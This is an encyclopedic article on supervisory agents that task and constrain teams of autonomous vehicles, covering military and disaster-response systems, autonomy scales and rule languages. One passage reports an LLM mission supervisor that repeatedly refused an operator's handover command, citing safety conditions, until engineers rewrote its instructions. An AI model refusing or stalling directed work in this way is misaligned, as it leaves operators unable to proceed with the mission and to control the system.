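# Supervisory agents that constrain autonomous vehicles in multi-robot command and control

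## Operators, supervisory agents and vehicles

In multi-robot command and control, one person directs a team of uncrewed vehicles through software instead of steering each vehicle by hand. The team may mix aircraft, ground robots, boats and submersibles, often from different makers. Each vehicle carries enough software to complete a task on its own. Another layer of software, between the person and the vehicles, assigns tasks and keeps the vehicles within limits that the person can change at run time (during the mission). Most of the literature on such limits comes from military programmes, and the rest comes from disaster response, civil drone work and robotic exploration.

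### What a vehicle decides and what a commander decides

An autonomous vehicle closes its own control loop. Many times a second, it reads its sensors, compares its position with where it should be, and moves its rotors, wheels or rudder to reduce the difference, without waiting for a person. Many such vehicles can also plan. An aircraft sent to photograph a quay can work out its own height, speed and turns, and fly around a crane in its way. It does not decide whether the quay is worth photographing or whether another vehicle needs the airspace more. Autonomy also varies between tasks on the same vehicle. An aircraft that lands itself may still need a person to tell a survivor from a heap of clothing in its pictures.

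The remaining decisions belong to command and control. In *Trust in Sparse Supervisory Control*, Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues (2013) define the term as directing teams of autonomous units, including human crews as well as uncrewed vehicles. They draw on a 2002 article by R. F. Willard, who gave a commander six tasks: keep decisions in line with the mission, maintain a current picture of events, check progress against the timetable, see that units follow procedure, respond when the enemy does something unexpected, and redistribute units when needs change. None of these tasks requires manual control of a vehicle. Limits on vehicles most directly help the commander see that units follow procedure, a task meant partly to prevent friendly fire and collateral damage.

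Hand steering leaves an operator little time for other tasks. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that each vehicle needs at least one trained operator, directing it constantly by remote control in all but the most basic tasks. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it follows a pre-programmed path. One pilot cannot make up for a shortage of operators by switching quickly between vehicles, because a hand-steered vehicle keeps following the last stick input. Radio delay makes steering harder, because a pilot who sees the picture late corrects late and then tends to overcorrect.

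Running the fast control loop on board the vehicle removes most of the difficulty. Delay then only slows how quickly a person can issue tasks and learn their results, and a few seconds of inattention no longer causes a crash. A person can still attend to only a limited number of vehicles, and that limit depends heavily on the task.

### The three parties

The operator is the human user who sets the team's goals and limits. In computing, an agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. A vehicle agent plans and controls the actions of one vehicle. A supervisory agent sits between the operator and the vehicle agents. It has authority over vehicles, and it assigns them tasks, monitors them or restricts them on the operator's behalf. Authority here means the power to control a resource, such as a vehicle's steering, in place of another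 agent or person. If a supervisory agent has authority over an aircraft's route and commands a turn, that command overrides the vehicle agent's own plan. A supervisory agent may be a single program at a ground station or several programs arranged in layers, some of them aboard the vehicles.

The division exists partly because the two kinds of software have different information. A vehicle agent has the battery level, the wind and the view from one camera. A supervisory agent has the positions and tasks of the whole team, so it can detect that two aircraft are about to photograph the same berth.

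Another reason is that a vehicle agent's behaviour can be hard to foresee. Lange and colleagues simulated seven vehicles patrolling a square area against threats that could appear on any side. Tactics learned by a neural network did as well as a hand-written script, and did better when the threats came from only two sides. With eleven vehicles, the learned tactics let no threat through, while the script did not improve significantly. The researchers still found the learned behaviour difficult to interpret, and a commander watching it would have the same trouble. An external limit that applies to whatever the vehicle's planner outputs at least does not require anyone to understand the planner.

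Two terms in this literature are ambiguous. "Supervisor" usually means the human in psychology and the software in control theory. "Policy" often means a rule imposed on a vehicle, but in machine learning, including the experiment above, it means the vehicle's own learned way of choosing actions. Calling an imposed rule a "constraint" avoids the second ambiguity.

### Orders and constraints

An order sets a goal, such as "survey the east quay". A constraint is a rule that limits what a vehicle may do, or adds something it must do, whatever its goal. An order lapses once the vehicle reaches the goal, while a constraint stays in force until someone lifts it or its conditions no longer hold. Commanders use both together. When the US military asked industry for software to direct mixed fleets, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan wanted it to accept plain language expressing "desired effects, constraints,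 timing, and priorities" (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026).

The difference is easiest to see with sets. Let *A* be the set of actions that a vehicle can perform at this moment, given its position, energy and equipment. Let there be *n* active constraints, and let *F*₁ be the set of actions that constraint 1 forbids in the present situation, *F*₂ the set that constraint 2 forbids, and so on. Then

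Allowed = *A* \ (*F*₁ ∪ *F*₂ ∪ … ∪ *F*ₙ)

In words: take everything the vehicle can do now, and strike out whatever at least one active constraint forbids.

Suppose an aircraft can fly north, fly east, hover or land. One constraint closes the airspace to the north, and another forbids landing anywhere but at base. This leaves flying east and hovering. If the aircraft has an order to reach a point further north, its vehicle agent will probably choose to fly east and look for a way round. The order influences which action the agent chooses but doesn't change which actions are allowed. As the aircraft moves, both *A* and the forbidden sets change, so the software must keep recalculating the allowed actions.

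Adding a prohibition never enlarges the set of actions a vehicle is allowed to take. An operator who closes an area mid-mission can therefore be sure, without knowing any vehicle's plan, that no vehicle has been allowed a new action. But the closure may leave a vehicle with no allowed action that leads to the goal or, in a bad case, with no allowed action at all.

Constraints come in several kinds, which enter the formula differently:

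- An authorisation permits or forbids a class of actions in a stated context. One that forbids contributes a set *F* directly. One that permits takes actions out of such a set, and so gives the vehicle more options: an area may be closed to everyone except the aircraft carrying medical supplies.
- An obligation requires an action in a stated context, or waives such a requirement. While a requirement applies, it rules out every action incompatible with the duty, which can include doing nothing.
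- A permission requirement obliges an agent to get the operator's approval before it acts. The action stays in the forbidden set until the approval arrives.

Constraints need software to enforce them. This software, called a guard, runs on or near a vehicle and checks each attempted action against the constraints in force.

### From undersea arms to teams of aircraft

The idea of supervising a machine that controls itself predates drones. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did much to establish the term "supervisory control" for this. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe a person who intermittently gives commands to a computer and receives feedback from it, while the computer is connected to the process under control. By the early 1980s, such work was common enough to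 worry human factors specialists. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was producing more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

Much of the early research concerned mechanical arms under the sea, where murky water and slow communication made direct control difficult. In an MIT system of the late 1970s, the operator set the goal and could intervene, while the computer handled the repetition. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator recorded a short program that made the arm grip the nut, turn it half a turn and pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance while pulling, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, went back and turned it again. Otherwise the nut was free, and the computer returned control to the operator. The operator could stop everything at any point with a button,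 or take over by pulling on the control stick.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed this field in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which introduced a ten-step scale of automation that later writers have often reproduced. The version they usually quote is given below.

| Level | Division of work between person and computer |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything without help |
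| 2 | The computer offers a full set of alternatives |
| 3 | The computer narrows the alternatives to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person only on request |
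| 9 | The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts, ignoring the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for weapons, because an operator who does not respond blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6. In the American Patriot air-defence missile's semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve a launch. In its automatic mode, Cummings and colleagues report that the operator has about 15 seconds to reject one.

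A single number describes a whole system only crudely, however. Cummings and colleagues cite a 2000 proposal by Parasuraman and others to give separate levels to four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A survey drone could then rate near the top of the scale for flying and near the bottom for deciding what its photographs show. Shneiderman (2020) objects more fundamentally that the scale puts human control and computer autonomy at opposite ends of one line, as though more of one had to mean less of the other. He measures the two on separate axes and recommends designs that are high on both. Constraints that an operator can change at run time fit his two axes better than the 1978 scale, because an aircraft may choose its whole route and still be under firm control if the operator can redraw the boundary around it at any moment.

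In the 2000s researchers extended supervision from one machine to teams, using software agents to divide the work. *In-flight demo of multiple unmanned aircraft autonomy system*, a notice from 2007, describes a flight by the British defence company QinetiQ. A converted BAC 1-11 airliner stood in for an uncrewed aircraft, and the operator directed it together with a group of simulated ones in a mock attack on a moving target. The operator gave strategic direction, while agent software aboard the airliner organised the group at the tactical level. Since only one of the aircraft was real, the flight tested the division of labour between operator and software more than coordination in crowded airspace. FlightGlobal reported that the approach kept a person involved at critical moments such as a ground strike, and suggested a civil counterpart in which a helicopter crew controls several search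 drones and a person positively identifies survivors.

As of late 2026, the arrangement is in small-scale combat use and in larger trials. The Straits Times reports that some Ukrainian units have drones that fly themselves to a chosen area and circle there until the operator assigns targets. The US Department of War moved its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme forward in November, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that the results of the programme's live tests will not be released until the competition behind it has ended.

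### A storm-damaged port

In a hypothetical mission, one operator has four aircraft and two ground robots at a port partly wrecked by a storm. The operator orders a survey of the quays, sheds and access road. A supervisory agent divides the area among the six vehicles, and each vehicle agent plans its vehicle's route.

Two constraints apply from the start. One aircraft must stay over the breakwater to relay radio, because the damaged buildings block the signal to the ground robots. Any aircraft whose battery falls below 25% must return to base. Both are obligations, but the relay duty binds one particular aircraft all the time, while the battery rule requires action only when an aircraft meets its condition.

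Midway through the survey, the operator learns that a rescue helicopter is coming and closes its landing zone to all vehicles. This closure is a forbidding authorisation. The operator draws the zone once, and the supervisory agent passes it to all six vehicles without anyone issuing a new survey order. An aircraft that was about to cross the zone can no longer do so and plans a way round. A ground robot already inside has to leave, and until it does, it may take only actions that lead it out. For an aircraft returning home with a low battery, the detour uses energy that it may not be able to spare.

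The battery and relay rules can conflict for the aircraft serving as the radio relay. When its battery is at 24%, the battery rule forbids it to stay over the breakwater and the relay rule forbids it to leave. Although the aircraft can physically do either, its set of allowed actions is empty.

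## How supervisory agents are arranged

In the port example, the supervisory agent is one program, but many systems divide the job among several. How they divide it determines which program first receives a new constraint and which vehicles the constraint then reaches. It also determines what the vehicles can still do after a program crashes or a radio link drops.

### QinetiQ's pool of aircraft

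The system that QinetiQ flew in 2007 grew out of work on simulated tanks. Horn and Baxter (2000), in *Issues affecting the Control and Co-ordination of Agent Teams*, wanted computer-controlled opponents for battlefield simulations that could act together and recover when a plan went wrong. They worked at the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency, the government body from which QinetiQ later emerged. Baxter and Horn (2003), in *A Multi-agent System for Executing Group Tasks*, extended the design to future uncrewed vehicles, and Baxter, Horn and Leivers (2008), in *Fly-by-agent*, described the version that controlled aircraft. It has four kinds of agent:

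- The user agent is the operator's point of contact. It holds all the aircraft as a pool of capabilities, so the operator can ask for a result without choosing the aircraft.
- A group agent runs one joint task, such as a search. It may command aircraft or other group agents, which allows a large task to have several layers.
- Specialist planners work out routes and similar details for the other agents.
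- Each aircraft has its own vehicle agent.

Agents send orders in a structure that Horn and Baxter call a coordination matrix. It lists the stages of a group's plan and, for each subgroup, a sequence of tasks. For each task, it gives the conditions for completion, the constraints that apply and the conventions for coordinating with others. An agent in the middle of the hierarchy holds one matrix with its own orders and a second that it writes with the orders for its subgroups.

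A constraint therefore enters the hierarchy with a task and moves down with it. This suits a limit that applies to one task, such as a height limit during a search, but is less convenient for a limit on the whole mission. If constraints were passed down only this way at the port, the helicopter's landing zone would have to appear in every group's matrix, including those of groups that formed after the operator closed the zone.

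The system distinguishes between goals the user specifies, goals the user delegates to the system and goals internal to the system. For example, the operator might specify a search of an area and delegate the choice of which aircraft looks where. A vehicle agent might then set itself the internal goal of reaching a point with a better view. Under Horn and Baxter's rule, a subordinate may not change the tasks in the matrix it receives, but it may re-plan any task it generated itself. This rule largely determines who may drop each kind of goal. Only the operator may drop a specified goal, and the software can only report that it cannot achieve it. An agent may drop an internal goal without asking anyone. The system can presumably replace a delegated goal while the delegation lasts, and the operator can take the decision back. The operator can also adjust how much the agents may do without approval.

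The operator can also disrupt a plan. Horn and Baxter imagine a user who takes over part of a team to steer it through a narrow short cut, meaning to hand it back afterwards. If the agent commanding that part has no information about the user's intention, the whole plan may fail. A user may instead want those vehicles for something else, in which case the rest of the group should re-plan and stop waiting for them. The two cases look the same from the outside. In 2000 the system could not yet handle a user's intervention during a mission. By 2003, Baxter and Horn's version let the user order extra tasks that drew vehicles away from the main mission, and the agents reorganised to account for the loss.

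### One order and one report

In late March 2007, QinetiQ tried the system with an operator who had an aircraft of his own to fly. According to domain-b's *Successful flight test of QinetiQ developed autonomy system for UAVs* (2007), the pilot of a Tornado fighter commanded the converted BAC 1-11 airliner and three simulated aircraft, with funding from the UK Ministry of Defence. The task was an attack on moving ground targets, with simulated weapons. An order and the reply to it went roughly as follows:

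1. The pilot told the four aircraft to enter an area, search it together and attack what they found.
2. The agent software organised the aircraft into a team and divided the work.
3. On the airliner, a computer about the size of a large shoe box turned the plan into roll, pitch and speed commands and fed them to the autopilot, as FlightGlobal described.
4. The aircraft sent simulated images of possible threats back to the fighter by high-frequency radio.
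5. The pilot ranked the targets and authorised the attack, and the aircraft coordinated the bombing among themselves.

The main constraint, a permission requirement, applied at the fifth step. The software could find targets and aim, but according to innovations-report's *World first as fast jet pilot directs multiple unmanned aircraft*, the pilot kept the final decision to fire.

A crew stayed on the airliner to monitor safety, take off and land, so the pilot had control only for the middle of each flight. The crews had also rehearsed the first sortie in a simulator with the same hardware and software that QinetiQ installed in the aircraft. The test pilot, Squadron Leader Andy Blythe, said in Flight International's *RAF fighter pilot controls four strike aircraft in trial* that managing the group was no harder than operating a targeting pod. His comment is encouraging, but it is one expert's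 impression of a rehearsed mission, not a measurement of workload.

During QinetiQ's earlier flight, the organising software was on board the airliner, so a broken link to the fighter would cut the team off from the pilot's approval but not from its organiser. The aircraft could go on searching but should not attack. Losing the aircraft that carries the organiser would be worse. The other aircraft would still have the orders they had already received, but nothing would redistribute the lost aircraft's work unless another computer took over.

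QinetiQ later separated the command layer from the software that flies the vehicles. Its ACCSIOM system (Airborne Command and Control for Swarm Interoperable Missions) converts standard NATO messages from a crewed aircraft into instructions for a swarm. *Jet Aircraft Pairs with UAV in UK's First Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Demonstration* (Mackenzie, 2024) reports that a Banshee Jet 80 drone carried the technology in flight. The swarm also had virtual members, and according to T3E, another company, Blue Bear Systems Research, supplied their individual behaviour. With this arrangement, an operator can apply limits to vehicles from several makers if the standard messages can express those limits.

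### Agents modelled on a command staff

QinetiQ gave each joint task its own agent. Soar Technology, an American company, instead divided the work by function, copying the staff of a military headquarters. Wood, Zaientz and colleagues built a prototype for the US Army, described in *An Intelligent Interface-Agent Framework for Supervisory Command and Control* (2004). In it, a tasking agent turns the commander's plan into assignments, a coordinating agent directs the vehicles that receive them, and a monitoring agent collects and filters reports.

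Suppose the plan requires observing a certain point with a particular type of sensor. The tasking agent consults a directory of vehicles and a structured description of their equipment, picks a suitable aircraft and passes the goal to the coordinating agent, which sends the aircraft its movement commands. The monitoring agent relays the aircraft's reports to the coordinating agent. If the aircraft cannot finish, the coordinating agent informs the tasking agent, which chooses a replacement or warns the commander that the plan has a problem.

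The tasking agent, at the top of the hierarchy, derives rules of engagement (limits on when and how a force may fight) from the commander's plan, and the system can issue changes to them during the mission. A commander can therefore add a new limit in one place. However, a failure of the tasking agent would affect the whole system, whereas a failure of one QinetiQ group agent would mainly affect one task. In the demonstration, for example, the system replaced an aircraft that it had lost. If the tasking agent had failed, no agent could have chosen the replacement.

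An order can also get lost as it passes through several agents, so Wood and colleagues wanted every duty to name both parties. In their notation, (OBLIGATED *x* *y* *a*) means that agent *x* must perform action *a* for agent *y*. They tied this to a theory of joint intention, under which *x* must also agree with *y* on whether the action succeeded or failed before its duty is finished. For example, an aircraft that reaches its observation point but cannot report has not finished its duty.

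A commander who has worked with a human staff should find the roles familiar, and programmers can update one agent when military doctrine changes without rewriting the others. But the evidence for the design is thin. Wood and colleagues ran it in one simulated scenario, in which a company of soldiers and robots stormed a walled compound, and they described its tactical reasoning as very limited.

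### Monitors that filter alerts

A supervisory agent can also monitor a mission from outside the chain of command. Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, call such programs execution assistants. An assistant compares incoming reports with the team's plan and alerts a person to deviations that matter. Wilkins, Lee and Berry built one version for army units with hundreds of soldiers and vehicles, and another for small teams of robots.

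Here the assistant monitors constraints. Wilkins and colleagues give "policy constraint violated" its own category of alert, covering standing limits such as rules of engagement and the safety of team members. In the army version, an alert leaves the decision to the commander, so the assistant cannot guarantee that anyone obeys the constraint. It comes closest to enforcement when someone requests fire on a target near friendly forces, because it warns that person and asks for confirmation before the request goes ahead.

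It is difficult to avoid overwhelming people with alerts. Wilkins and colleagues separate the value of a piece of information from the value of interrupting someone with it. Information the commander already has is worth nothing, and even useful information may not justify an interruption during an ambush. They estimate both values with rules of thumb. By default, the assistant treats a deviation as significant only when a unit is at least 150 metres out of position or 30 seconds late. After an alert about a friendly unit, it suppresses similar ones for 120 seconds. After 12 minutes, it stops assuming that the commander remembers an alert.

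The researchers tested the army version on a simulated battle. The most detailed 90 minutes of the battle produced more than 45,000 events, and the first filter let about 13,000 through. In a typical run, the battalion commander's assistant issued 73 alerts in that time, or about one every 74 seconds. The researchers and their military experts judged that fewer than 10% of alerts should not have been issued, and that the assistant had missed nothing important. But they had helped design the system they were judging, and they had no data on how many unwanted alerts a commander would tolerate.

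The arrangement tolerates failures well. Each level of command runs its own assistant, and all the assistants use the same position data. An assistant cut off from all the others therefore keeps most of its functions as long as one source still supplies positions. If an assistant crashes, its user loses a source of warnings but orders still get through.

In the robot version, each robot carried an assistant that sent alerts to both the human and the robot's own controller. Wilkins and colleagues tested it in simulation and then on two physical robots that chased two others. By default, the assistant sent an alert when a robot had been silent for five seconds, which proved useful for finding hardware and network faults. Some alerts changed what a robot did. If a robot lost the robot it was chasing and was searching aimlessly, a standing rule made it abandon the pursuit mid-mission and return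 to its patrol.

### Teams with no fixed leader

Robots that monitor one another use bandwidth and computing time to do it. In the team that Wilkins and colleagues built, each robot processed two position reports a second from its own sensors and two from every teammate. In a team of *n* robots, each robot handles at least 2*n* reports a second, so the whole team handles at least 2*n*², which is 18 for three robots and 200 for ten. A single central monitor would need to handle only 2*n*, or 20 for ten robots, but the team would lose its monitoring whenever that program failed. Central monitoring is not necessarily more accurate either. Wilkins and colleagues cite experiments with automated pilots on a simulated battlefield, in which distributed monitoring used simpler algorithms than central monitoring and did better.

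Some designs distribute command as well. The best-known early one is STEAM, described in Milind Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork*. It relies on joint intentions, the theory Wood and colleagues also used. Horn and Baxter give the example of two drivers, one following the other until he recognises his way home. If they act independently, either may turn off and leave the other confused. As a team, they commit to telling each other when the goal is complete, impossible or no longer relevant. STEAM's agents communicate to keep such commitments. The team can reorganise if a member fails in its part or a new task has no one assigned to it.

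Horn and Baxter borrowed this theory but added an agent to represent each group, which they regarded as the main difference from STEAM. This matters for constraints because the group agent holds the authoritative list of what its members may do. In a team without one, a new limit works only when every member has received it, and a member that missed the message will continue under the old rules, possibly unnoticed.

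*Preliminary Experimental Results of Context-Aware Teams of Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Martinez-Lorenzo, Hudack and colleagues, 2021) describes a field test with ten small drones that shows how uneven the spread of messages can be. The researchers loaded control rules into each drone before the flight and let the drones coordinate through occasional messages. Three drones were to find a person and follow them to a car. Four were to track the car and, when the person got out, call the last three to take off and follow the person.

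| Group | Task | Drones that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the person and follow them to the car | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | Fly to set positions and track the car | 3 of 4 |
| 3 | Take off when called and follow the person | 1 of 3 |

Martinez-Lorenzo and colleagues counted the mission as a success because at least one drone did its job at each stage. This redundancy helps with a search, where one drone in the right place may be enough, but not with a prohibition, which fails if even one drone misses it. Only one drone in the second group sent the call for take-off, and two of the three drones waiting for it stayed on the ground. The researchers listed lost data packets among the likely causes of trouble. But all three drones in the first group received the command to land, including the one that never found its target.

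A team can also plan ahead for communication failures. *Planning Not to Talk* (2022) develops joint plans that still work when communication fails, for missions in which the team must reach certain states and avoid others. Every vehicle takes off with the states to avoid as constraints, so the limits that planners foresaw still apply if it loses contact. However, a vehicle that is out of contact cannot receive a new limit, such as the closure of a landing zone.

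### Language models in the chain of command

In the 2020s, developers began to put large language models between the operator and the vehicles so that operators could give orders in ordinary English. *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*, by Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan, describes COLA, a system that uses OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. A Mission Supervisor agent talks to the operator and to three aircraft agents, named Red, Yellow and Blue. All four agents are language-model agents with different instructions.

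The operator might type "yellow come home, reassign 25-28 to blue". The model only translates this into two function calls, one that sends Yellow back to its launch point and one that gives waypoints 25 to 28 to Blue. Conventional software carries out the calls and passes commands to the autopilots. Reports come back the same way. When an aircraft agent reports a low battery, the supervisor gives that aircraft's remaining waypoints to another aircraft.

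Ludwig and colleagues tested COLA in simulation and then in four flights, each with three real aircraft that take off vertically and cruise on wings. Human safety pilots launched the aircraft and handed them over in the air. The first and fourth flights worked from handover to return, except that in the first, wind made an aircraft miss its last waypoint, so its automatic return never started and a person had to override it. In the fourth, the operator unexpectedly ordered one aircraft home early and gave its waypoints to another, and the agents handled the change.

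The second and third flights failed at the handover because the Mission Supervisor refused to take control, reporting that safety conditions were not met. The team suspected an error in the reported altitude and changed the code, but the Mission Supervisor refused again. The operator kept repeating the command because there was no other way to proceed. Before the fourth flight, the team revised the safety wording in the model's instructions, and the handover worked.

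COLA's rules are written as text in those instructions, alongside descriptions of the available functions and examples. Text is quick to change, but it is hard to tell what a change has done. New wording may have corrected a misreading or made the check more lenient, and one successful flight is not enough to tell which. Ludwig and colleagues concluded that such systems need deterministic safety logic, meaning ordinary code that always gives the same output for the same input. COLA also relies on one supervisor for much of its coordination. When that supervisor refused, the safety pilots still had control of the aircraft, but the mission could not start.

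GURU, a system from the Los Angeles company MSBAI, lets a language model translate what the operator wants into a structured internal format and help people review evidence, but not make consequential decisions (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026, *GURU*). For teams of aircraft, a planning layer selects a course of action, a faster layer turns it into short movements, and a third layer carries them out. A separate rules engine can reject a tactic that needs more working aircraft or better radio contact than the team has, and it can force a fallback when no permitted tactic remains.

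In the intended design, each aircraft runs its own copy of the controller, using its own observations and any messages it receives, so it does not depend on a central program during the flight. Grosvenor and colleagues cite CODE, a US military research programme in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. Some of its trials took place without communications or satellite navigation.

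The aircraft controllers were tested only in simulation, with courses supplied in advance, so the results do not show how well a language model passes on an operator's orders. A run counted as a success if at least half of the team reached its objective. The learned controller never succeeded early in training, but by the end it succeeded in 48% of 256 unfamiliar scenarios and 43% of a second set. GURU's headline figure of 200 aircraft comes from a test of computing speed, in which one graphics processor advanced a single 200-aircraft scenario at 1,774 aircraft-steps a second, or about nine steps a second for the whole team.

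In another comparison, a further round of training raised the success rate from 56% to 70% but also raised the share of scenarios with a collision from 2.1% to 3.9%. In this prototype, the rules engine does not enforce the distance between aircraft. One of the controllers penalizes closeness, but weighs that penalty against others, such as the penalty for distance from the goal.

Suppose a route through a gap takes 40 seconds but brings two aircraft 10 metres closer than the required separation, while the way round takes 70 seconds. If the controller adds a two-second penalty for each metre of shortfall, the gap scores 40 + 2 × 10 = 60, and the controller takes it. With a four-second penalty, the gap scores 80, and the controller goes round. A constraint would rule out the gap however much time it saved. Grosvenor and colleagues name a hard separation limit, checked by something other than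 the controller, as the next step for the aircraft teams.

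## Writing constraints and enforcing them on vehicles

Turning a penalty like GURU's into a constraint requires a limit written in a form that software can check and a program to check it. Much of the groundwork dates from the 2000s, when two American research institutes designed languages for restricting a team of agents during a mission. SRI International developed TRAC (Taskable Reactive Agent Communities), and the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition developed KAoS. TRAC builds the check into each agent's decision-making, while KAoS runs it outside the agent.

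### Permission, consultation and preference in TRAC

In *Directing Agent Communities*, Myers and Morley (2001) started with agents that could already do their jobs unaided. Each agent has beliefs about the world, goals, and a library of plans for reaching them. A plan has a cue (the goal or event that triggers it) and preconditions. When something happens, the agent decides whether to respond, which applicable plan to use, and how to fill in the plan's blanks, such as which bridge to visit first. The agent makes all these decisions alone unless the operator has restricted it.

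TRAC gives the operator several ways to restrict them:

- A permission requirement covers a named class of actions. For example, an agent may have to ask before it abandons any survey task with a priority above 3.
- A consultation requirement passes a choice to the operator. If the agent needs a site for a staging base, the operator picks the site, whereas under a permission requirement the operator would only approve or reject the agent's pick.
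- A strategy preference steers the agent's choice between plans. An operator might want helicopters to survey only those sectors that trucks cannot reach for more than a week.

A permission requirement has two parts. The first describes the agent's beliefs, its goal and what it is doing now. The second describes the restricted activity using tags, called features, that programmers attach to each plan. A rule about the feature "Abandon" covers every plan with that tag, including plans the operator has never seen.

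Myers and Morley tried the language in TIGER, a prototype that directs simulated trucks and helicopters after a hurricane in Central America. A coordinator agent hands out tasks, and each vehicle has its own controlling agent. Suppose a truck is surveying a bridge, a task of priority 5, when the coordinator passes it a medical emergency. With the permission requirement above in force, the truck's agent would proceed as follows:

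1. It finds the plans that fit the event. It can abandon the survey and go, postpone the survey and go, or ignore the emergency.
2. It ranks them, and abandoning the survey happens to come first.
3. It checks that plan against the permission requirements and asks the operator for approval.
4. The operator refuses, so the agent takes the next plan on its list. Postponing the survey needs no approval, and the truck sets off.

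The operator's refusal may have achieved little, because the rule applies only to plans with the "Abandon" tag. The truck could still postpone the survey and never resume it, which would have the same effect as abandoning it. An operator who wants the survey finished has to restrict postponement too, or base the rule on whether the survey is completed.

If the operator refuses every plan on the list, the agent does not respond to the event. A truck can safely stay still while someone reconsiders, but an aircraft with a low battery cannot wait. The aircraft's library should therefore contain at least one plan that never needs approval, such as landing at base.

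Preferences are weaker than permission requirements. One of Myers and Morley's examples is a preference for responding to a medical emergency that affects more than ten people, if its severity exceeds the priority of the current task. The agent ranks such a response above the alternatives but may still do something else, for instance because it lacks the resources. An ordering of the rules resolves direct conflicts between preferences.

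TIGER could not yet handle limits on the team as a whole, such as keeping two trucks within 15 miles of headquarters. Each TIGER agent chose its plans separately, but whether one truck may leave depends on where the others are. The port's relay rule avoids this problem by naming one aircraft. If it required only that one of the aircraft stay over the breakwater, the agents would have to agree on which one.

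### Rights and duties in KAoS

Developers usually bury a robot's limits in its code, where hardly anyone else can find them. That was the complaint of Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control*. Even where an operator can adjust a speed limit, there is often no way to add that a higher limit applies in an emergency. A KAoS rule therefore names an actor, an action and a situation. It is either an authorisation or an obligation, and each has a positive and a negative form. For the port mission, the four forms could look like this:

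| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The aircraft carrying medical supplies may enter the closed area | No vehicle may enter the landing zone |
| Obligation | An aircraft with less than 25% battery must return to base | The relay aircraft need not return until its battery falls below 15% |

A "negative obligation" only waives a duty, although the name is easy to misread as a prohibition. The relay aircraft in the last cell may therefore still return early.

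Johnson and colleagues illustrate the language with a robot that must beep before it moves. A programmer could add the beep to that robot's code, perhaps with a switch to turn it off. In KAoS, the operator can instead require all robots to give a warning before moving. The software uses an ontology, a structured dictionary that records, for example, that a certain model is a robot and that beeping and flashing lights are both warnings. The rule therefore covers robots that join the team later, and a robot without a loudspeaker can comply by flashing its lights.

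KAoS stores its rules in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which suits automated reasoning. Bradshaw, Uszok and Montanari write in *Policy-Based Governance of Complex Distributed Systems* that OWL rules are long and hard to read, and that programmers usually have to do part of the work of applying a general rule to a particular machine. Operators use menus and never see the OWL text, but someone still has to define the terms that the rules use. If a developer forgets to list a robot's siren as a warning, a rule about warnings won't cover it.

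### The landing zone as a rule

For the helicopter's landing zone at the port, a permission requirement in the style of TRAC might read:

```
Agent context:
  Belief: (CLOSED Landing-Zone)
Permission-constrained activity:
  Features: Move
  Roles: Route
  Role constraints: (CROSSES Route Landing-Zone)
```

Under this constraint, an agent that believes the zone is closed must ask the operator before adopting any plan that routes the vehicle through it. The operator then refuses each request. With a strategy preference against such routes instead, the operator would not have to answer requests from up to six vehicles, but an agent could still cross the zone if it had no other plan.

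A KAoS rule, put into plain words instead of OWL, would have these parts:

```
Type:     negative authorisation
Actor:    any vehicle in the port team
Action:   move
Context:  the move would take the vehicle into Landing-Zone
```

This version blocks the move without asking anyone. The TRAC agent checks a plan when selecting it, so the route has to be known by then. KAoS instead checks the movement command when the vehicle tries to carry it out, so it catches a route that changed along the way.

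The wording of the context matters for the ground robot already inside the zone. If the rule forbade all movement within the zone, the robot would have to stay where the helicopter is supposed to land. Forbidding only movement into the zone lets the robot drive out but does not require it to. The operator therefore needs a second rule that obliges any vehicle inside the zone to leave by the shortest safe route.

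### Delegating with a playbook

Both languages add limits to tasks that the operator assigns separately. In Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, the task and its limits are parts of one instruction. Christopher Miller, of the American company Smart Information Flow Technologies, modelled the Playbook interface on a sports team's book of plays. A coach who calls a play can leave most of the details to the players because they all know what the play involves. Miller lists five ways to delegate, shown here with examples from the port:

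| What the operator gives | Example |
|---|---|
| A goal | Have pictures of every quay by noon |
| A full or partial plan | Survey the quays first, then the sheds |
| Negative constraints | Do not cross the landing zone |
| Positive constraints, which Miller calls stipulations | Use the aircraft with the thermal camera for the sheds |
| Statements of value | A picture of the access road is worth twice a picture of a shed |

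For the first four, the software must either do as instructed or report that it cannot. For the last, it tries to obtain as much value as possible. Miller calls the statements of value a "policy", though the word also has other meanings. Such a policy forbids nothing, and a vehicle may ignore a low-value item.

One prototype plans attacks by uncrewed combat aircraft on airfields. The operator chooses the play "Airfield Denial" and must then supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The software's model of the play already includes flying in, attacking and flying out. The operator can let an automated planner complete the plan or specify more detail, such as the formation or the altitude after take-off. In extreme cases, five selections are enough to produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

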